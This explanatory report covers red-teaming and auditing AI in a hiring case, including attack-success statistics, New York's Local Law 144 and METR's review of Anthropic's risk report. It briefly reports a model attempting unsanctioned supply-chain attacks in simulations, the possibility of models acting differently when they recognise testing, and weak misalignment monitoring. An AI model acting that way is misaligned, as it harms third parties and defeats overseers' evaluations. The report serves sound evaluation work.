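|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Varying prompts, holding multi-turn conversations, scoring replies |
| garak | Leon Derczynski; now an Nvidia project | Running ready-made probes and applying detectors to the replies |
| Inspect | AISI | Running a defined evaluation, including dialogue, tool use and grading by a model |
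| Petri | Anthropic | Simulating a scenario, with language models playing the users and tools |

PyRIT suits testers who already have an objective. They choose from its prompt sets, attack strategies and scorers, and can add their own. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it moved their team from fully manual probing to manual work supported by automation. Garak needs less preparation and is useful for a first scan, but its stock probes test for general weaknesses and don't cover a particular employer's adjustments policy.

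AISI has extended Inspect since releasing it in April 2024. It published a toolkit for isolating agents in August 2025 and guidance on Inspect Scout, which analyses transcripts, in early 2026. Later in 2026 it released optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough, and Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did over a long run.

Petri removes much of the danger of testing agents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of OpenAI's model in which language models simulated every action, so nothing reached the outside world. Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour there as important evidence.

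The employer could write its first 200 attempts by hand, then use PyRIT or Inspect to run several thousand variations. Staff still have to supply the adjustments policy and define what counts as a failure. They should also record each tool's version and settings, because a tool update can change the results even when the assistant hasn't changed.

### AI help for novice testers

Most employers don't have experienced red-teamers, so it would be useful if AI could help ordinary staff do the work. Park and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a system based on WeAudit, Wesley Deng and colleagues' 2025 tool for auditing image generators.

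WeAudit guides users through six activities: exploring prompts, inspecting outputs, reflecting on harms, reporting them, discussing them and verifying them. Other people help them through worked examples, shared explorations and discussion. In a several-week field study, users found subtle failures that others had overlooked. AI practitioners considered the reports actionable and wanted to include them in their evaluations.

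Park and colleagues added AI agents to this procedure. One suggests questions to try, another flags possible failures in the conversation, a third drafts the report, and a fourth groups the finished reports for the practitioners who review them. The human tester chooses what to send, decides whether a reply is a failure and submits the report.

The researchers recruited 71 students from one course at a US university, most of whom had never done any red-teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a shopping assistant with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it. About half had the help first.

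| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attempts, all students | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Thirty students had a higher success rate with the agents' help, six had a lower one, and the other 35 found no failures either way. As a group, the students had already tried every type of attack without help, so the agents mainly led more of them to try the less common types. The suggestions were most useful to students who had no idea where to start. Six students said the suggestions narrowed their thinking, for example by leading them to write prompts in the same style.

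Students were much less independent when they judged and reported. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The flagging agent reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and in 96% of these the student recorded the same type of failure as the agent. Yet the students counted only 51 attempts as successful, so they seem to have kept the agent's labels even for replies they did not consider failures. If the students were right, fewer than one in five of the agent's flags was correct.

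This also makes the rise from 4.0% to 14.2% harder to interpret. The students judged their own attempts, so the agents may have helped them attack better or made them readier to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing who had help. The students also mostly sent single messages, so the study provides little evidence about failures that develop over a long conversation. On balance, the evidence supports using AI to suggest attempts, but the employer's testers should grade each reply before seeing the AI's verdict, which could sway them.

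Park and colleagues then showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI in e-commerce. One started with the most severe failures, another with the most frequent, and a third with privacy and fairness problems, which that practitioner's team would escalate however rare they were. The practitioners wanted to see what the testers had covered, replay successful attacks, and check the auditing agents themselves. They asked when the suggested attacks were last updated and whether the suggestions were becoming repetitive. "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents," one explained. If failures fall from one month to the next, the product may have improved, or somebody may have changed the agent that flags them.

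### Grading the replies

Suppose the employer's testers make 200 attempts as ordinary applicants asking about adjustments, and the legal team confirms four failures. The attack success rate is 4 ÷ 200 = 2%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.8% to 5% by Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages. If 500 applicants a year ask about adjustments, that range means between four and 25 wrong answers a year. This assumes the testers' questions resemble real ones. Testers tend to look for awkward cases, so the real rate may be lower.

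People can grade 200 replies, but grading 5,000 automated attempts requires a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models work well for simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. They are probably less reliable in employment law too.

Even a fairly good grader produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good replies, and the true failure rate is 2%:

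| | Number | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 90 |
| Good replies | 4,900 | 147 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | **237** |

Only 90 of the 237 flags (38%) are right. If nobody checks them, the employer will report an attack success rate of 4.7%, more than twice the true figure. The employer would also underestimate the effect of a fix, because the grader would still flag 3% of the replies even if engineers eliminated every failure. The reported rate would then fall only from 4.7% to 3%.

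In principle, the employer can correct the rate:

true rate = (flagged share − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

Here the formula gives a failure rate of (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02. In practice, the employer would have to estimate both error rates from replies that people have already graded. If the grader flagged nine of 300 good replies, its true wrong-flag rate could be from about 1.6% to 5.6%. At 5.6%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible.

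Having a person read all 237 flagged replies is simpler and takes about four hours at one minute each. This would confirm 90 failures, or 1.8%. To find out how many failures the grader misses, the employer can test it on replies that people already know are wrong. A random sample of unflagged replies would be a poor check, because only about one in 500 contains a failure.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

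Companies often use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a fix worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims. They liken the problem to a medical trial in which researchers compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The new treatment would look better even if it did nothing, and adding more patients wouldn't correct the error.

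Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. This depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the testers pursue, what resources and access they have, and how they combine repeated attempts. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure its intended quantity. A grader that makes more mistakes on one system than on the other breaks this condition.

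The employer could report three different rates for the same assistant without anyone lying:

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ask each question once; the legal team grades the reply | 2% |
| Ask each question once; count the model grader's flags unchecked | 4.7% |
| Ask each question ten times and count it if any reply fails; the legal team grades | 18% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries when each try has a 2% chance of failing. It assumes that every question is equally risky. If four of the 200 questions always failed and the rest never did, asking each question ten times would still produce failures on only 2% of them. The employer can find out how the risk is spread by asking each question many times. Microsoft's team did this when it checked an image generator for gender bias, sending each prompt 50 times and labelling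 the people in the images by hand.

The same caution applies within the hiring case. The paired test found errors in 4.5% and 8% of the assistant's replies, compared with 2% here. The lower rate does not show that adjustments are a safer subject, because the two tests used different questions and the paired test counted every wrong answer.

If the employer wants to choose between two language models, a benchmark is better than red-teaming because both models answer the same questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary. Benchmarks measure known harms and make models easy to compare, while red-teaming takes more human effort but can find new harms and harms specific to one product.

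### Ranking, fixing and retesting

Suppose that in three of the four failures the assistant wrongly denied extra time, and in the other it invented a deadline for requesting a quiet room. With so few failures, it is better to rank them by how bad the result is, whether an ordinary applicant could trigger it and whether someone could correct it in time than by frequency alone. All four score badly on these criteria, but the wrong denials come first because applicants are unlikely to question them, while an applicant who has missed a false deadline may still phone to ask.

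At Microsoft, the red team finds problems and the product teams fix them. In the hiring case, the fix is the approved text about adjustments. Before that text goes live, the red team should repeat each of the four failed conversations several times, since a language model may answer correctly once by luck.

In this example, three of the four now produce the approved text every time. The fourth still gets a generated answer, because the applicant wrote "I read slowly" without mentioning a disability or an adjustment. The team therefore widens the filter to cover descriptions like this one. It also tests ordinary questions about vacancies, to check that the wider filter doesn't answer them with the adjustments text. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that fixes can introduce new risks and recommend several rounds of attack and repair.

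Finally, the team needs to test the fix on new questions, because it may work only for the old ones. If 200 new attempts produce no failures, the result is encouraging, because at the old rate of 2% that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The true rate may still be above zero. A rate of 1.5% would produce no failures in 200 attempts about one time in 20, and ruling out a rate of 0.5% with the same confidence would take about 600 attempts without a failure. A fall from four failures to one would be weak evidence of improvement, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

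### Making the result count

Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming can become "security theater", reassuring regulators and the public without dealing with the risk. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. They found no common standard for reporting results, and only half the exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour. It was often hard to tell whether the developers had fixed what the testers found. Because of conflicting interests, an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, and outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it.

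Feffer and colleagues relied on what companies had disclosed, and public reports would rarely mention a model that a company decided to withhold. Their six cases also date from 2023 or earlier. In every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the cases don't show that it is useless. The criticism is most convincing for companies that announce a red-team exercise without disclosing what it covered or what they changed.

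Feffer and colleagues list questions for before, during and after an exercise. Three seem especially useful to the employer: how much risk is acceptable, who is responsible for the fix, and how anyone will know that it worked. The employer should answer them before the first attempt. It could decide, for instance, to keep generated answers about adjustments off unless 600 new attempts produce no confirmed failure.

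The report on the exercise should state who tested, for how long, on which version, and how they graded the replies. It should include every attempt, successful or not, so that an outside auditor with access to the assistant can repeat some of them. It should also list what the team left out. The employer's team tested only adjustments thoroughly, so its 2% does not cover false application deadlines or wrong advice on work permits.

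## Auditing a system from inside and outside the company

The employer in the hiring case now has an impact assessment, a plan for comparing rankings by age, and a red-team report on its chat assistant. An internal auditor can check this work, and an outside auditor must conduct the yearly bias audit that New York City requires for the ranking model.

### The steps of an audit

Internal and external audits follow much the same steps:

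1. Set the scope: the system, its version, the period and the question to answer.
2. Write down the criteria, which are the requirements that the auditor will check.
3. Agree what the auditor may see and whom they may interview.
4. Collect the evidence.
5. Test it, for example by recomputing figures or repeating red-team attempts.
6. Write the findings, each of which compares the evidence with a criterion.
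7. Get management's response, with an owner and a deadline for every fix.
8. Return after the deadline to check that the fix works.

An audit criterion has to be precise enough that the system could fail it. The employer's impact assessment already contains a good one, which requires approved text to replace the assistant's generated answers about adjustments by 18 December 2026.

Suppose the internal auditor asks about extra time in every language the careers page offers, and finds that the French version still generates its own answers. The finding should state the criterion, what the auditor saw, which saved conversations show it, and how it could affect French-speaking applicants. The manager of the careers website then promises a fix by a certain date. After that date, the auditor asks the same questions again to check whether the problem has been fixed.

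Managers may also reject a finding, but they should then record their reasons and the name of the person who accepts the risk, so that the next auditor can see both.

### An internal audit, stage by stage

The best-known procedure for auditing an AI system from inside a company comes from Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of the team worked at Google. They intended the audit to run during development, so that it could still change the product or stop its release. Their framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages:

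| Stage | What the auditors do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use, the company's principles and similar systems | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built the system and how, interview them, and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; overview of the system; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents that development should have produced | Checklist of documents, including datasheets and model cards |
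| Testing | Try to trigger the failures that matter most | Test results; chart rating each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on fixes with the engineers | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

In the mapping stage, auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering. Staff list how each part of the system could fail and what would happen as a result. The auditors use this list to choose their tests and update it with the results. The design history file, an idea from medical device regulation, collects the documents from every stage so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

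Raji and colleagues describe audits for two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors notice that 77.8% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger, and that the booth could exclude people who smile differently, such as some autistic people. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces and leave smile detection off until a customer turns it on. The other client wants to screen reports of child abuse, where a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. The audit might delay or end that project.

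Both clients are invented, so the paper doesn't show that the framework changes decisions in a real company. The argument for it rests on experience in aerospace, medicine and finance, where audits and careful records have long been routine. That experience is decent evidence for keeping the records, but weaker evidence that an AI company would cancel a product on its auditors' advice, since those industries also have outside regulators. SMACTR has no separate stage for follow-up, so a company that adopts it should add one.

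In the hiring case, the internal auditor can start from the impact assessment, which already covers much of the scoping. The main gap is likely to be documents about the ranking model, because the vendor holds them. Raji and colleagues allow auditors to make a team write missing documents afterwards. Each of these should carry the date it was actually written, because otherwise a risk analysis from March could look as though someone had considered the risk before the purchase.

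### What 60 clean records show

The employer's comparison of rankings by age depends on last year's 4,000 hiring records, too many for an auditor to check one by one. Suppose the internal auditor draws 60 records at random, compares each with the original application, and finds no errors in the age group, the rank, or the note of whether a recruiter read the application.

If a share *p* of all the records is faulty, the chance of drawing 60 without a fault is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest fault rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

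(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049, or 4.9%

As many as 195 of the 4,000 records could therefore be wrong. The auditor can report that the fault rate is probably below 4.9%, but not that all the records are correct. Dividing three by the number of clean records in the sample gives a quick estimate of this limit, here 5%. The auditor would need a sample of 299 records, all clean, to lower the limit to 1%. If one of the 60 had been faulty, the limit would have been about 7.7%.

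This calculation works only if the sample is random and the auditor recognises a fault on sight. An auditor would learn little about the other files from sixty chosen by the head of recruitment. Even a random sample can miss a small group. Only 40 applicants belonged to the ethnic group whose impact ratio was 0.70, and a sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them. The auditor should check all 40 of those records separately.

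### What the auditor can see

An auditor's conclusions can go no further than their access. For the ranking model, the main levels are:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What they can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit altered CVs and compare the rankings | Whether the model treats particular applications differently | Why it does so, and how real applicants fared |
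| Model internals | Inspect the inputs, code and training data, and rerun the model without a certain input | Which inputs produce a gap | Whether recruiters follow the ranking |
| Documents and staff | Read assessments, logs and messages, and interview people | Whether staff followed the procedure, and who knew what | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |

Records of past rankings add something that test CVs can't, because the auditor can use them to calculate selection rates for real applicants.

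Outside auditors tend to get the least access. Raji and colleagues note that these auditors can see only a model's outputs, since companies often protect training data as a trade secret. An employer that buys its model from a vendor is partly an outsider too. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its system.

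Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. In the hiring case, an audit of the model alone would miss that recruiters stop reading partway down the list.

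Companies can also attach conditions to access. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors who had to disclose the purpose of a study before using a platform's data. One auditor complained that companies mostly let in people willing to praise the technology. A journalist warned that inside access "can actually be a trap", because it may show so little. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor asked for but did not get.

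The employer has the best chance of getting access when it renews the vendor's contract. It could ask for a test account, a history of model versions, past rankings in a usable format, and an interview with an engineer who worked on the model.

### Tools for auditors

Ojewale and colleagues wanted to know whether auditors have the tools they need. They held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. They also collected 390 tools and sorted them by stage of the audit:

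| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Finding harms and choosing what to audit | 43 |
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Getting access through the company's own interfaces | 12 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Communicating results | 2 |
| Advocating for change | 13 |

These counts come from the paper's text. Its overview table gives slightly higher figures for every stage except communication, including 194 tools for standards and 126 for performance. Both sets add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. In both sets, most of the tools help auditors choose what to measure or carry out the measurement, and very few help them get a company to act on the result.

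The tools for standards are also less useful than their number suggests. They include 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% contain code or data. Some practitioners found the guidance too vague to apply, and others found it too focused on fairness. Many adapted existing tools or built their own. In an earlier survey of 152 auditors that Ojewale and colleagues cite, only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit.

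An auditor's findings can depend on who made the tool. For-profit organisations built 75% of the tools for controlled access but only 19% of those for independent data collection. Tools for independent collection give auditors more freedom but also more work, because a program that collects data from a website may stop working whenever the site changes.

The researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks, mostly in North America, and stopped searching for tools in September 2023. Newer software has probably filled some of the measurement gaps. The shortage of tools for communicating results would matter even in a small audit, because the head of recruitment has to understand a finding before acting on it.

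### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The vendor may offer a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, instead of access. The certification body first reviews documents such as the AI policy, the risk assessment procedure and the list of responsibilities. It then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow these procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks every year.

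The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers. It also writes a "statement of applicability", listing the standard's controls and explaining any it has left out. The auditors check that the organisation sets risk criteria and applies them, but the standard does not set a maximum gap between groups of applicants.

A certified vendor can still sell an unfair model. Suppose the vendor's policy requires a bias test before each release and sets the lowest acceptable impact ratio at 0.70. A model with a ratio of 0.72 passes, and the vendor files the result. The auditors, who may never have run the model, find that staff followed the procedure. Certifying the product would require testing a specific version against requirements for that kind of product.

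The certificate is still some evidence that the vendor keeps records and assigns responsibility for problems. The employer should ask for the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, since the certificate might cover a different office or product line. The employer should also ask for test results for the version it uses.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

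The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with the number of people left out because their sex or ethnicity was unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and continue to use the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. According to Wright and colleagues, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same model can therefore have different duties. In the hiring case, the ranking alone determined which applications recruiters read, so the employer should assume the law applies. It can leave the ranking off for New York jobs until it has an audit.

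Even a lawful audit could fail to reveal problems the employer already knows about. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 1,220 of the 2,400 men and 780 of the 1,600 women did so, giving rates of 50.8% and 48.8% and an impact ratio of 0.96. But recruiters read only the 928 highest-ranked applications, and at that cutoff the ratio was 0.82.

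The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The small ethnic group with a ratio of 0.70 makes up 1% of applicants, so the auditor could omit it from the published table. The required audit doesn't cover age or disability. The employer should ask the auditor to add the ratio at the real cut-off, the numbers for small groups, and the comparison by age.

Some auditors already go further than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria for governance and risk assessment to the required statistics. It draws partly on its authors' work as auditors, so they have a commercial interest in broader audits, but the extra criteria would at least cover how recruiters use a ranking.

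### How employers and auditors responded

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and often found the search frustrating.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs didn't meet the definition. Others may have sent the notice by email or hidden the audit deep in their website. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others should have. When the team wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

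Publishing a bad result can also be riskier than publishing nothing. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant sue for more than that. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Such decisions may help explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers found (2.3%) were below 0.80.

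*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later examined a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, published up to November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This is a share of audits, whereas the 2.3% is a share of individual ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.80, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

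The quality of the data is a bigger concern. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. If those people instead resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28%. Some audits lacked data for more applicants than they included.

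Auditors may use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats anyone. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. The employer in the hiring case should ask for results on its own 4,000 applicants and use pooled figures only as a supplement.

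Auditors were often dissatisfied. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Some auditors with published work did not agree to take part, so the interviews may overrepresent people with complaints, but the studies of published audits support the same conclusion.

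### Enforcement, and the position now

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and at first it relied mainly on complaints. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce it, because applicants rarely know that a model ranked them. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found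 one.

The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They expect stricter enforcement, but they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and gains when employers worry about fines. *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, supports part of their forecast. It describes a tougher approach to enforcement since a new mayor and commissioner took office in January 2026, although their early measures concerned consumer fees and subscriptions.

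The law was still in effect in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026) cited its enforcement gaps as an important development for employers. An employer that counted on nobody checking in 2024 would be unwise to count on that now. The employer in the hiring case should keep the audit report, the data behind it and dated copies of its notices. If it decides a tool is exempt, it should write down why.

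### A review with privileged access

AI developers sometimes show outside reviewers material that the public can't see. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

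METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

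The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report to work from, and they called their own review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not check that evidence against the company's systems. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback, which did not affect their conclusions.

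METR has since gained much more access. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced near-employee access to its internal tools for six METR staff. Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. It could still remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that the details could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal and describe the kind of evidence missing.

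METR also used this wider access to review Anthropic's account of the risks from automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions, so they depend on METR's competence and independence.

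SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be one. The essay calls METR understaffed and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. The point about authority is hard to dispute. The broader claim looks weaker now, because METR published its criticism of the risk report after the essay appeared in September. Still, a reviewer may be able to expose a weak argument but unable to make the company act on it.

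### Independence and payment

The company pays internal auditors' salaries and usually pays external auditors' fees. Local Law 144 forbids auditors from having a financial stake in the product or the employer's results, but the employer still chooses and pays them, which gives auditors who want next year's contract a reason to be lenient.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how payment affects AI audits, but Wright and colleagues cite several pollution studies that found false data from companies and their auditors. One is a two-year field experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and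 had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered. AI audits also involve more judgement than measuring smoke, which probably makes leniency harder to detect. A single employer can't create a central fund, but it can take some of the pressure off the auditor:

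- Someone other than the head of recruitment chooses the auditor.
- The contract fixes the fee in advance and covers more than one year.
- The auditor does no consulting on the systems they audit.
- The auditor may publish a correction if the employer misrepresents the result.

The main argument for internal audits is that auditors can interview staff, read drafts and raise problems before release, when they are easier to fix. Raji and colleagues note that external audits tend to happen after a system has harmed people. But internal auditors share the company's interests, and their work can turn into reputation management. Ojewale and colleagues warn of "audit washing", in which an audit gives false assurance.

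External auditors are easier for applicants and regulators to believe than internal ones. Groves and colleagues cite earlier research in which independent third-party audits tended to be better than internal audits. However, a company can restrict what external auditors see, and a narrow audit with an impressive name may reassure people more than it should.

The employer can use the internal auditor for questions that need frequent checks and access to staff, such as whether recruiters read every application. The outside auditor should calculate selection rates from the original records instead of accepting the employer's summary. The outside auditor should also receive the internal auditor's findings, including those that managers rejected.

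## Building tools that product teams will use

Responsible AI tools help only if recruiters, engineers and website managers use them during ordinary work, often close to a deadline. Otherwise, an internal auditor may find that staff filled in the employer's forms the day before the audit or never opened them. In *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a data scientist at a financial institution says their team doesn't use a free fairness toolkit because it didn't fit their workflow and came with no guidance on when to use it.

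A company that builds or adapts an RAI tool should first study how people do the work now, choose a group of users and a decision the tool will help them make, and try rough versions with them. It then has to place the tool in an existing step, such as a design review or release approval, train people, and make someone responsible for keeping it up to date.

### What 161 studies found

The broadest evidence on why this is difficult comes from the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, which covers peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, then followed citations until they found nothing new. They excluded papers that presented a tool without studying practitioners. Two of the researchers recorded each paper's methods and findings, and the whole team helped group these into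 themes.

Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. The review's evidence is therefore mostly about what practitioners say they do.

In studies published before 2023, responsible AI work usually depended on individual employees who cared about it, and often began only after a public incident. Some developers discovered bias by chance or started an informal check after a casual conversation at work. Later studies describe in-house procedures for fairness testing and companies where good documentation counts towards performance targets.

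Most of the evidence for this shift compares different groups of people, and the newer studies could recruit from specialised jobs that had barely existed before. A follow-up by Emmanuelle Vaast is more convincing because it covers the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad move towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this is better evidence of awareness than of practice. The few studies of regulated fields, including human resources, are less encouraging. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it.

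Three obstacles appear in most of the papers:

- **Too little knowledge (more than 120 papers).** Engineers struggle to explain test results to managers and compliance staff, who struggle to turn policies into instructions that engineers can follow. Misuse of fairness toolkits is one consequence.
- **Weak organisational support (more than 120 papers).** RAI staff often have to work within product teams' deadlines and budgets, which may leave time only for superficial checks.
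- **Tools too general for the product or stage (more than 100 papers).** In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 executives, companies struggled to apply large technology firms' guidelines, largely because these didn't match the stages of development. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool for a particular application, field or stage.

These figures count papers that mention an obstacle, so they don't show how many companies face it or how much harm it does. The participants were mostly Western. The review gives conflicting figures for studies with US participants (about 80% in one passage and 38% in another), but only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Few of the studies concern generative AI, and none appeared after August 2025, so the review offers little evidence about the newest tools for agents. The organisational obstacles seem the most likely to persist, because deadlines and budgets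 cause them whatever kind of model a company uses.

### Studying the work first

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, show what tool designers can learn by first studying how practitioners work. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 people. In the main interviews, they asked people to recall a time when their team found a fairness problem, and to imagine going back with an oracle that could answer any question. They then asked how the team currently tried to find out what they would ask it. This encouraged people to describe what they needed without limiting themselves to what existing tools could do.

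Most interviewees thought the training data was the best place to intervene, whereas most academic fairness methods took the data as fixed and adjusted the model. Collecting more training data was the most common approach, reported by 73% of survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. One engineer working on automated essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect them from, and software that adjusts a finished model can't help with that.

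Most existing methods also required data on each person's sex or ethnicity, which many teams didn't have. One team working on automated hiring built a program to guess these from names and internet addresses, but found it unreliable and decided not to use it. Of the respondents asked, 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual data would be very useful.

21% of respondents said their team gave fairness high priority, and 36% said it gave fairness no priority. Interviewees often did fairness work on their own initiative and in their own time. Holstein and colleagues had sought out teams whose products had received press coverage for bias, so these interviewees may have been unusually motivated. Other teams probably find it at least as hard to make time for this work.

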